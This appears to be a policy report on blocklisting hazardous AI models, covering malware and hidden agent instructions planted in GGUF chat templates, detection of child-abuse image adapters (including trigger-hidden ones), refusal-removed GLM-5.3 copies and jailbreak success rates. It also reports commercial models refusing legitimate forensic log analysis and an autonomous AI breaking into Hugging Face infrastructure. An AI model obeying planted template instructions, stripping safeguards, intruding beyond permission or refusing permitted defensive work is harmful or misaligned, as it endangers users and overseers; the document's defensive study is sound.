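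Two of the five files hid a Windows program after the last table of weights, in a part of the file that software such as llama.cpp never reads. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The uploader changed the template so that the model began every answer with a command, and the malware ran only if the user ran that command. Safetensors would have prevented the uploader from hiding the program this way, because its loader rejects a file with extra data after the last table.

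The other three files had templates containing hidden instructions for AI agents, programs that can act on a user's computer, to download and run a script. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates more than a year earlier, in July 2025.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about the live files. The possible size limit may be one reason. Another is that one of the hidden programs was compressed, which removes the byte patterns that signatures rely on, much as packers do for ordinary malware. The uploader of the two Windows files first published them with harmless templates, then replaced the templates two to four days later. A hub that scanned files only on first upload would have missed the change, so scanning at every commit matters.

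Five is a minimum, because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, and other attacks use neither. In May 2026 a repository imitating a real OpenAI release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reported that it contained a Python script that downloaded password-stealing malware. The Hacker News (2026) put the repository's downloads at about 244,000 in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that figure. Hugging Face removed the repository after outside researchers identified it.

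Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV and three model scanners on the custom code that comes with some models, and found no problems in the parts that run when a model loads. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mostly inspect weight files. The researchers then tried 7,657 published malware-detection rules, which look for byte patterns like antivirus signatures do. At least one rule matched in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 7%. But 83% of the matches came from a rule that identifies a file format for 3D drawings, and the researchers did not regard the results as clear evidence of malware. A hub that blocked every match would have removed thousands of repositories, probably almost all of them harmless.

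Even good scanners can classify the same model differently. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa.

### Other hubs

Siddiq and colleagues also compared Hugging Face's published security measures with those of four other hubs, as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Automatic malware scanning |
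|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.7% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.2% | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.6% | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | None documented, but maintainers review every contribution |

Some hubs may scan files without saying so, but hubs' checks still differ widely. ModelScope warns users about custom code only after they have downloaded a model. A malware author removed from Hugging Face could move to a hub with weaker checks, and so could the uploader of a blocklisted model.

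Civitai compares new files with its own list of models optimised to produce child abuse images, as its figures on blocked uploads show. It bans those files because of what the models do, even if the files contain no malware. These documents don't mention such a check for any of the five hubs.

### A safe file can hold a dangerous model

The scanners check whether a file will attack the computer that loads it, not whether the model would help someone harm others. A model fine-tuned to write malicious software and saved as an ordinary safetensors file would pass every scan on Hugging Face.

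The word "harmful" can mean either problem. In *How to ensure safe usage?*, a July 2026 thread on the company's forum, Sebastian, the administrator of a small server, asked how to stop people from downloading harmful models. One reply distinguished uncensored models from models that could endanger the server, and Sebastian explained that he meant malware.

The uploaders of the five files from November advertised all of them as uncensored or refusal-removed versions. Düzgün has published a tool that strips out hidden data and cleans the template without changing any weights. Running it on one of these files would produce a safe file containing the same refusal-removed model, which malware scanners would have no reason to flag.

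Malware is also easier to ban. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days, but removing a malware-free file because of what the model can do is more contentious.

### Where a list check would fit

The VirusTotal lookup is the closest thing the hub has to a blocklist check. It compares file hashes with a database that another organisation runs, and a check against a list of dangerous weights could work the same way. But the hub retrieves VirusTotal's results when someone opens a repository or file page, and shows them as information. To block a listed model, it would have to check the hash before making the file public.

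Whenever the list grew, the hub could quickly search the files already on its site, because it has their hashes. Even if it held 20 million files and checked only 100,000 hashes a second, the search would take a little over three minutes.

In November, after Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories, KIberblick found a copy of one of the files on another hub, where its page showed 173 downloads. The journalists confirmed the match from the SHA-256 hash alone, without downloading the model. If the two hubs had shared a hash list, the second could have found the copy with a single lookup.

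Outsiders have found it harder to search by hash. In 2025 a user asked Hugging Face for this feature in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, and one reply said that no public lookup existed. The user noted that anyone could build one by collecting every model's hash, but that this would strain the hub's servers. By 2026 Mozilla.ai had published *GGUF Index*, a tool that records the hash and web address of each version of a GGUF file. A researcher with a hash from a shared list can use it to look for copies without the hub's help.

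This convenience creates a risk that lists of abuse images largely avoid, because anyone who can read the blocklist can look up a hash in an index of hashes and addresses and find where to download the file. The organisation running a blocklist for weights should therefore keep each entry confidential until the hubs have removed the file, or at least limit who can read it.

### What deeper checks would cost

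Hugging Face had about 2.2 million public models in October 2025 and 3.27 million in late November 2026, a gain of about 2,700 a day. The estimates below use 3,000 uploads a day to allow for deletions. They are based on a typical upload of 7 billion weights and on prices of $0.20 an hour for an ordinary server and $2 for one with a graphics processor. They could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

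| Check | Work per upload | Cost per upload | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the file's hash | Far less than a second | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Fingerprinting a sample of the weights | 2 minutes on an ordinary server | $0.007 | $7,000 |
| Asking 300 dangerous questions | 5 minutes on a graphics processor, plus grading | $0.40 | $400,000 |
| Ten demanding tests of hacking ability | Hours or days of work by an AI agent | $10,000 | $11 billion |

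Based on Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprinting time for modelDNA, fingerprinting all 3.27 million existing repositories would take about 109,000 hours of computing and cost about $22,000. A thousand servers could finish in less than five days. Comparing the fingerprints with the list would add little.

Hashing every table of weights, which would catch partly altered copies, is also practical. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes (2.56 million gigabytes). At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, one computer could hash all the tables in those repositories in about 22 days, if the storage system could supply the data fast enough. Hashing small chunks would take about a year and a half.

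Asking a model questions costs more because the hub has to load and run the whole model. The estimate assumes that each answer is about 500 words long and that another model grades it, with grading making up roughly half the cost. The largest models need a server with eight or more graphics processors, so testing one might cost $25 or more. Even then, a short test would not show how much a model's answers would help someone do harm.

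The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of about $1,000 for each of GLM-5.3's working attacks. A small model would be cheaper to run, so the $11 billion estimate is probably far too high. Even at a hundredth of that, testing every upload would cost $110 million a year.

Hubs could save most of this money by testing only models that differ substantially from ones already tested. A plain quantized copy rarely needs its own test, and a fingerprint would usually show which model it came from. Fine-tuned models are harder to skip, since a small change to the weights can add a dangerous ability or remove refusals. A hub might ask those models the 300 questions and reserve the expensive tests for major new releases. Testing fifty such releases a year would cost about $500,000, which several hubs could split if they accepted the same results.

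## Can models made to generate child abuse images be outlawed and detected?

A model made to produce child abuse images would pass a malware scan as easily as any other model. Thorn puts these models in its category 2c. Of all the weight files a blocklist might cover, they are the closest to the pictures on the existing lists, and hardly anyone would argue for keeping them available. British law has long banned making or possessing the pictures, but it did not ban the models offenders build to make them.

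### The British offence

Parliament created an offence aimed at the models in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. For England and Wales, the section makes it a crime to do either of the following:

- make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or in helping to create them
- possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that someone made or adapted for that use

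The Act's term for such a thing is a "CSA image-generator". "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover a full model, an adapter of a few megabytes or a website that runs a model for its customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

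Whether a model counts as a CSA image-generator depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted it. A general-purpose image model does not qualify merely because a user could produce abuse images with it. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images. A blocklist could use this definition, but it would have no comparable one for models that help with hacking or biological weapons.

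A file's purpose is not always obvious, however. A note by Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, describes adapters that make people in a picture look younger, which offenders combine with sexual prompts or with models for adult content. These adapters could also have innocent uses, such as showing a grown-up character in a film as a teenager. A court could look at the maker's messages and other files to decide what an adapter was for, but a hub's moderators would usually have only the file and its description.

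#### Defences

Someone charged with possession has a defence if they never asked for the file and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator can argue that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but someone charged with making one cannot. Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom have defences for their own work. The defendant has to prove the defence in every case.

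An organisation that wants to run a list can't hash a file without having a copy, and possessing a copy is the offence. The crime-prevention defence would probably protect it, but a charity may not want to depend on a defence that it would have to prove in court. The factsheet describes a safer route under another part of the Act, which lets a minister permit organisations to hold generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed this power and offered to audit AI models before and after their release.

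#### Protection for hosts

A model hub stores files that strangers upload, so it might possess or supply a generator without knowing it. The Act protects a host if it did not know what the file was when the user provided it and promptly removed the file or disabled access once it knew. This protection covers any provider of an online service, which would include a model hub.

The Act does not require hosts to search for generators, just as American law does not require companies to search for abuse images. But a match between a hosted file and a shared list of files that analysts had already examined would be strong evidence that the host knew what it was storing.

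The English offence covers acts done abroad by British nationals and by organisations formed under British law. A foreign hub with no British company behind it would be harder to prosecute.

### Is the offence in force?

Law firms have given conflicting accounts of when the Act took effect. In May, Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) stated that it would take effect on 29 June 2026. In July, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported that only certain provisions had come into force on that date.

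The Act supports DWF's account. Under section 255, some listed provisions took effect immediately and others two months later, which explains the June date. Most of the rest, including section 72, take effect on dates that a minister sets by regulations. The governments of Northern Ireland and Scotland set the dates for their own versions. In August 2026 the official legislation website still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

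Section 72, which covers child abuse image generators, is easily confused with section 99, a separate offence that targets software for making fake nude pictures of real people. DWF listed measures on "purported intimate image generators" among those already in force, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced police guidance on them in October. A reader could take either document to mean that section 72 was also in force.

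Section 72 was therefore probably not in force at the end of August. It may have started since, because ministers have kept bringing parts of the Act into force. The website's contents page for 6 November recorded new regulations for a different section. Until section 72 starts, optimised models remain "not currently illegal" in Britain, as the factsheet described them in May, even though the images they produce are illegal.

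### The United States and the European Union

No US federal law explicitly bans models made to generate child abuse images, according to a March 2026 review by the IWF. Prosecutors can use the ordinary child pornography laws against someone who makes AI images of a real child, and obscenity law against someone who makes wholly artificial ones. But a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production. Gullon-Scott's *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (2026) contrasts the US approach with that of Britain, where possessing the images is a crime however they were made.

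An American law against possessing a model would probably meet the same constitutional objection, at least for models that depict no real child. The objection would be weaker for a model trained on photographs of an abused child, because each new picture harms that child again. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill senators reintroduced in May 2025, would increase the liability of companies that host abuse material, but the IWF does not describe it as covering models.

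American hubs can remove these files without a criminal law by banning them in their terms of service, as Civitai does. The main effect of the legal gap is that a hub that does nothing may face no penalty for hosting the model itself.

In March 2026, EU member states and the European Parliament were still negotiating a revised directive on child sexual abuse. The proposal would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess, distribute or offer AI models designed to produce abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supports the Parliament's version. It was still pressing for action later that year in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, so the EU had probably not adopted the directive by then.

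### What investigators have found

In December 2025 the IWF found 202 models available on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims, and others that of child actors or young athletes. The IWF also found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims, according to the Home Office factsheet. Europol reports that a group at INTERPOL compiled an overview of hundreds of adapters and models that dark web users had mentioned. Europol also describes a forum devoted to AI-generated abuse images that had more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026, though one person may hold several.

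These figures are not estimates of the total number of models. The IWF believes the true number is likely to be much higher than monitoring can show, because people also share models over encrypted networks and keep them on private disks.

The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These counts are a poor measure of the number of models, since one model can produce any number of images.

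Many of the files in circulation are adapters. An ordinary home computer can train one in minutes from a small set of photographs, and the file is small enough to send in a message. If a hub blocks an adapter, its maker can train another on the same pictures, and the new file will have a different hash.

Offenders also avoid services that could identify them. The IWF and Europol both report that forums tell members to run models on their own machines and forbid requests for online generators. A hub's blocklist would not affect files traded on such a forum. But Europol adds that the makers of these models usually start out on mainstream sites for AI developers, and Civitai's removals show that some of the files reach ordinary hubs.

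### Who keeps a list?

No public body appears to share hashes of these models. Thorn's partial set and Civitai's internal list are the only known examples.

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers set up a register of intimate images shared without consent and make rules requiring internet companies to share information such as hash codes, according to Kingsley Napley. Sections 72 to 74 of the Act set up nothing similar for image generators. Investigators already collect some of the information a list of these models would need, since the IWF has examined individual models and INTERPOL's group has recorded hundreds of others. Someone would still have to obtain the model files lawfully, confirm what they do and hash them.

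### Judging an adapter from its weights

In July 2026 researchers at AISI published *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to judge an adapter that nobody has examined before. The usual evidence is poor. An uploader can write anything in a description, and a moderator who tests a suspect model by generating pictures may commit a crime. The researchers collected the descriptions and embedded records of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site. Only 21% contained a detailed training record. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, a term that users type to call up what the adapter has learned.

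The researchers therefore looked at the weights. In the simplest case, where an adapter has learned only one thing, the full-sized table of changes that it adds to the base model is

Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ

Here *a* is a list of numbers that stands for the cue, such as a word in the prompt, *w* is the direction in which the adapter pushes the model's internal numbers, and *γ* scales the push. For an input *x*, the adapter adds *γ*(*a*ᵀ*x*)*w*, so the input affects how hard the adapter pushes, but the push is always along *w*.

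Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8), *a* is (1, 0) and *γ* is 2. The table of changes has rows (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0). An input of (5, 7) gives an output of (6, 8), which points in the same direction as *w*. If the maker trains the adapter to respond to a different cue, (0, 1), the rows become (0, 1.2) and (0, 1.6). The cosine similarity between the two tables is 0, so a comparison of raw weights would treat them as unrelated, even though *w* has not changed.

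Software can recover this direction without knowing the cue. It is the table's leading left singular vector, *u*₁, the output direction in which the table stretches its inputs most. Real adapters learn more than one thing, and copying or compressing them adds errors, so the direction can shift. Africa and colleagues adapt a known theorem to limit how far. If *g* is the gap between the table's two largest singular values, and the disturbance to the table has size *ε*, smaller than *g*, the sine of the angle by which the direction turns is at most *ε*/(*g* − *ε*). A disturbance one-tenth the size of the gap can turn it by no more than about 6 degrees.

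The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the layers through which the text prompt steers the picture. The oldest of the three base models in the study has 16 suitable tables.
2. Compute the leading direction of the adapter's change to each table.
3. Join the directions into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for that base model.
4. Give the list to a simple classifier, which estimates what kind of subject the adapter has learned.

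These steps take only arithmetic on a small file, so the hub does not have to load the base model, enter a prompt or generate an image.

#### Harmless stand-ins

The classifier needs labelled examples, but the researchers could not lawfully or ethically make adapters that produce abuse images. They trained harmless ones instead and used the apparent age of the person pictured as a stand-in for the child-related part of what the classifier is meant to detect. The main benchmark has 957 adapters, each trained on a single subject from a public collection. Of these, 300 were trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, 300 on particular groups of animals or plants, and 357 on birds, scenes, objects, textures or types of land cover. The researchers varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on a particular combination of them.

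### How well it worked

Africa and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen example from the target group higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With three age groups, they tested each group against the other two and averaged the results.

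The method scored 0.993 on apparent age. If 100 of the 300 adapters showed children, there would be 20,000 pairs of one adapter that shows children and one that doesn't, and a detector with this score would put about 140 of them in the wrong order. The method scored 0.976 across all seven subject categories in the main benchmark. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.50, as it should if the signal comes from the adapters rather than a fault in the test.

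A high AUROC does not show how a detector behaves on files unrelated to its task, so the researchers also tested the age detector on 627 adapters for birds, scenes and other such subjects. It could answer only child, youth or adult, so complete uncertainty would give each a probability of about 0.33. Its highest probability averaged 0.367 and never exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for a confident answer. It also made no confident errors on 100 adapters for individual people whose ages were not labelled.

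Even with no confident errors among 627 adapters, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 200, which would mean many false flags at a large hub. The unrelated adapters were also easy cases in one sense, because few people would mistake a land-cover adapter for one that depicts children.

The signal survived the ordinary changes that defeat a cryptographic hash.

| Change to the adapter | AUROC on apparent age |
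|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Multiplying all weights by 4 or by 0.25 | 0.992 |
| Storing the weights in 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 0.990 |
| Adding random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Adding random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

Four-bit storage weakens lineage tests much more for whole models than for adapter files. An adapter file contains only the change from the base model, so the rounding errors are small compared with that change. This resistance to rounding may not hold if someone merges the adapter into its base model and then quantizes the merged model.

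#### Adapters that hide their subject

An adapter can behave normally until the user types a secret trigger word. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that revealed a person's age group only after such a word, and 60 similar ones that needed no trigger. The AUROC was a perfect 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and averaged 0.83 for those with one, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. The researchers compare these figures with a chance level of 0.33, which is the probability of guessing one of three groups correctly. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than they suggest.

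The result for children is encouraging because a moderator who tried a few prompts would miss a hidden subject. But only 22 of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records combined a rare trigger word with the training technique that helps hide the subject, so most makers either don't hide their subject this way or leave no record of doing so.

### Probing a model's activations

In *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed an alternative method that runs the model without producing a picture. Image generators of this type start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image emerges. As Africa and colleagues describe the method, the tester loads the adapter into its base model, leaves the prompt empty and starts the process from many random patterns of noise. The tester records the activations (the numbers that pass through the middle of the network),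 averages them and trains a classifier on the result.

Africa and colleagues ran this method on their own adapters, using 1,024 starting patterns and 30 steps for each.

| Task | Weights only | Activation probing | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 | Not reported |
| Group of animal or plant | 0.987 | 0.860 | Not reported |
| All seven subject categories | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.995 |

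Reading the weights worked better for age, and activation probing worked better for birds, scenes and textures. Combining them worked better than either alone, so each method detects something the other misses. The comparison may favour the weights method a little, since its inventors tested both methods.

Activation probing needs a graphics processor and takes more than 30,000 steps for each adapter (1,024 starts of 30 steps). A hub could reserve it for adapters already flagged by the other test, which needs less computing power. Running a suspect model also brings the tester closer to the legal problem that both methods try to avoid, because the model computes a compressed form of an image even if nobody turns it into a picture. A hub would want legal advice before running one.

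### What the tests leave out

The study's biggest limitation is that its stand-in involved only children, while an adapter for abuse images combines children with sexual content. A detector for apparent age would also flag an adapter that draws children for a picture book or one that a parent made from family photographs. A hub would need a second detector for sexual content, and the two might not work together on a combination that is new to both. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee that they would.

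They did test harmless mixtures, training 270 adapters on combinations of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% child. The detector's estimate rose steadily with the share of children and passed the halfway point when that share was about 55%. An adapter trained mostly on adults would therefore usually score below that point, so a hub might need a lower threshold to catch it, which would flag more innocent adapters.

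Another of their experiments suggests that the age detector would perform worse outside the laboratory. Every face in the age test came from one collection, so the detector may have learned something peculiar to that collection. For birds, the researchers had two collections. A detector trained on both scored 0.957, but detectors trained on one and tested on the other scored only 0.77 or 0.85. Real offenders use many sources, so the age detector could score well below 0.993 on their adapters.

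Each base model also needs its own detector, because the tables have different shapes. This is manageable on public hubs, where three families of base model account for about 91% of the adapters whose base the researchers could identify. However, they tested only one model from each family. The method has not been tried on fully fine-tuned models, which Europol says many offenders use as well as adapters. The researchers also did not test adapters that have learned several subjects, adapters stacked on top of each other, or adapters that change only other parts of the model.

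Africa and colleagues found two further evasion techniques that were "moderately effective" and withheld the details to avoid helping offenders. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge how well the detector works against someone trying to evade it. The techniques may not stay secret for long. The detector's training data are harmless and mostly public, so a skilled offender could build a similar detector and experiment with it.

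### From a score to a decision

Unlike a hash list, this detector can flag an adapter minutes after it is uploaded, before anyone has examined it. It can also recognise a second adapter trained on similar pictures, which lineage tests do badly.

The hub gets only a probability, though, whereas a hash match would make it nearly certain that an analyst had already judged the file. A person would have to investigate each flagged file, and the usual way to check an image model is to generate images with it. Moderators could instead read the description and any training record, look at the uploader's other files, or pass the adapter to an organisation with permission to test it. If that organisation confirmed the suspicion, it could add the file's hash to a shared list so that other hubs could block exact copies without repeating the work.

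Under the British law, a host is protected from liability until it knows that it is storing a generator, but the Act does not specify whether a detection score of, say, 0.9 counts as knowledge. A hub that scans its files and leaves a flagged one online while it investigates may therefore be in a weaker legal position than a hub that never scans. A cautious hub would disable every flagged adapter at once, including harmless ones such as the picture-book illustrator's.

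## On what grounds could a lawful but hazardous model be listed?

British law defines a child abuse image generator by its maker's purpose. No law gives a similar definition for a model that helps with hacking or biological weapons, so anyone who wanted to blocklist one would need another justification. Hugging Face already faces this problem with models modified to remove refusals.

### One model removed, others left up

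In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out its refusals and advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered a second version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders described their models in much the same way as the removed one. The makers of one said they had built it for offensive cybersecurity and that it had produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and not others.

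The company's content policy leaves room for both outcomes. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from a service that archives companies' terms, records bans on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The first rule depends on the maker's purpose, and removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that the maker wanted to attack anyone. The second is hard to apply to a model, which produces nothing until a user asks. Moderators' main evidence is therefore the uploader's description. Relying on it could explain the October removal, but not why models with similar descriptions stayed up.

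The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a requirement that uploaders take steps to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate such material, so a model's abilities matter whatever its maker intended. The clauses on malicious code contain no such wording. ConductAtlas (2026) also records a clause that lets Hugging Face moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. The company can therefore remove almost any model, but uploaders can't predict from the policy which ones it will remove.

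### What the original model can do

In September 2026 Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3 could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded against known browser flaws in 12% of attempts (Stokel-Walker), or 50 of 410, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). If the attempts were independent, chance could move each figure by about three percentage points, so this test doesn't show which model is better. In a second test, on 100 tasks involving other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, scored zero.

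Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells those models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

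These results make the October removal look less important. A patient attacker can get much the same help from the original GLM-5.3 as from a refusal-removed copy, and Vonk puts the cost of removing the original's safeguards at about $1,200. The copy mainly helps people who lack the patience, skill or money to get past the safeguards themselves.

### Earlier decisions by hubs

Hugging Face had no content policy when it first had to decide whether to block a lawful but hazardous model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how in 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Kilcher let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the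 model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled its one-click tools. Staff later decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" that could equally serve research into detecting hate speech.

Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, and argue that this makes them harder to moderate than ordinary posts. Models also contain content, because they can reproduce material from their training data. A moderator can therefore object to a model as content, based on what it produces, or as a tool, based on a prediction of what its users will do.

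Hubs have also been inconsistent about models that imitate real people. Hugging Face removed several models that generated audio of the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In one case, a co-founder justified the removal by citing Hugging Face's rule against impersonation without consent and the terms of a separate piece of software, which ruled out "political purposes". Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too.

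Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Its users then organised to copy the models to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported the result two months later. Hugging Face had made consent a core value of its policy (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023), but it either had no rule matching Civitai's ban or did not enforce one. If the two hubs had shared a list at the time, they would have disagreed about thousands of entries.

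A hub can enforce its rules by testing models instead of relying on their descriptions. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine top image-editing models on Hugging Face complied when asked to undress an AI-generated person. The researchers then built a prototype that automatically runs a similar test on the apps the site hosts. A hub could test language models this way too, but judging whether an exploit works is much harder than seeing whether a picture shows a naked person.

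### The case for leaving refusal-removed models up

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann thinks the user decides whether the answers do harm.

Security researchers make a more practical argument, that defenders often need to handle the same material as attackers. Hugging Face ran into this in July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into part of its infrastructure, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first asked commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A Chinese account, 华卫's *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (2026), reports that AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead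 of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a vetted model ready before an attack.

This is good evidence about open-weight models but weaker evidence about refusal-removed ones, because the company appears to have used the ordinary GLM-5.2. About a week earlier, CAISI (2026) had found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which may be why it didn't refuse.

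On the other side, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees a large difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research as evidence that criminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusal removal works, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the resulting models.

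### Four possible grounds

The GLM-5.3 model with its refusals removed that was still online in November is a useful test case. Its title advertises the missing refusals but, unlike the title of the version that was taken down, doesn't mention attacks.

#### A hub's own rules

Each hub would list whatever its moderators had removed under its own policy. Hubs could start doing this immediately, but the test model would probably not be on the list, because it stayed up under those rules.

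Listing the removed version could also block a file that the policy might allow. Moderators apparently removed that model because of its description, but a hash identifies the weights, so the list would still block the file if the uploader renamed it and uploaded it again with a neutral description. If the two versions have similar weights, a weight fingerprint would match both, and the hub would have to explain why it had approved one of them.

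Older guidance from Hugging Face described judging flagged models case by case, with options such as making a model less visible. This approach suits a tool with good and bad uses, but other companies can't easily adopt case-by-case judgements as their own. GitHub's rules would conflict more directly with a hash list, which is meant to remove an item and its copies permanently. GitHub allows dual-use security content, including exploits, because it considers publication a net benefit to security research. It restricts such content only in rare cases of widespread abuse, temporarily where feasible, and says it does not aim to remove any item or its copies permanently.

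The moderators may also have commercial reasons to be lenient. Stokel-Walker reports that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, and Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open-weight models.

#### An agreed industry taxonomy

Hubs could instead agree on categories, as GIFCT's members did for terrorist content and Thorn did for image models, but they would have little to build on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment.

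A taxonomy for hacking would have to measure both what a model can do and how readily it helps. A small model that answers every question may be unable to write a working exploit, so listing it would achieve nothing. The test model has strong hacking ability and almost never refuses, so it would belong in the top category.

The original GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. It refuses some plain requests but often complies when the user tries a simple trick. If members tested refusals with plain requests, they would list the test model and leave the original off, although attackers could get similar help from either. If they tested with tricks, they would have to list one of the most capable open-weight models. Companies whose business depends on open models would probably prefer the test with plain requests.

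The definition would also determine the length of the list. Listing models by their labels alone would have put more than 6,500 Hugging Face models on it in July 2026. A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had found over 11,000 uncensored models by mapping how models and training data were related and using a small set of labelled examples to identify others.

#### A failed official assessment

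Government institutes already test open-weight models. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they used ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing on which Anthropic later scored GLM-5.3. An institute can give every model the same tests, so its judgements would be more consistent than those of moderators reading descriptions.

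However, these assessments compare models with each other and don't appear to set a pass mark. Choosing one would be difficult. If the limit were a 10% success rate on ExploitBench, for example, GLM-5.3 would fail, with 50 successes in 410 attempts. But that result is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 16%, so a repeat of the test could reverse it.

A pass mark also measures only ability, which defenders can use too. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. A developer can't restrict published weights to people it trusts, so an institute would have to weigh good and bad uses together.

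Under this ground, the test model's own refusals would hardly matter. Its abilities come from GLM-5.3, so if GLM-5.3 failed, the test model and nearly every other version would fail too, and a weight fingerprint could find most of them. Listing them would end the inconsistency on Hugging Face, but it would also remove a whole family of models that many people use for ordinary work. If GLM-5.2 had failed a similar test, Hugging Face might have had to remove the model it used in July to investigate the break-in.

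#### A statute

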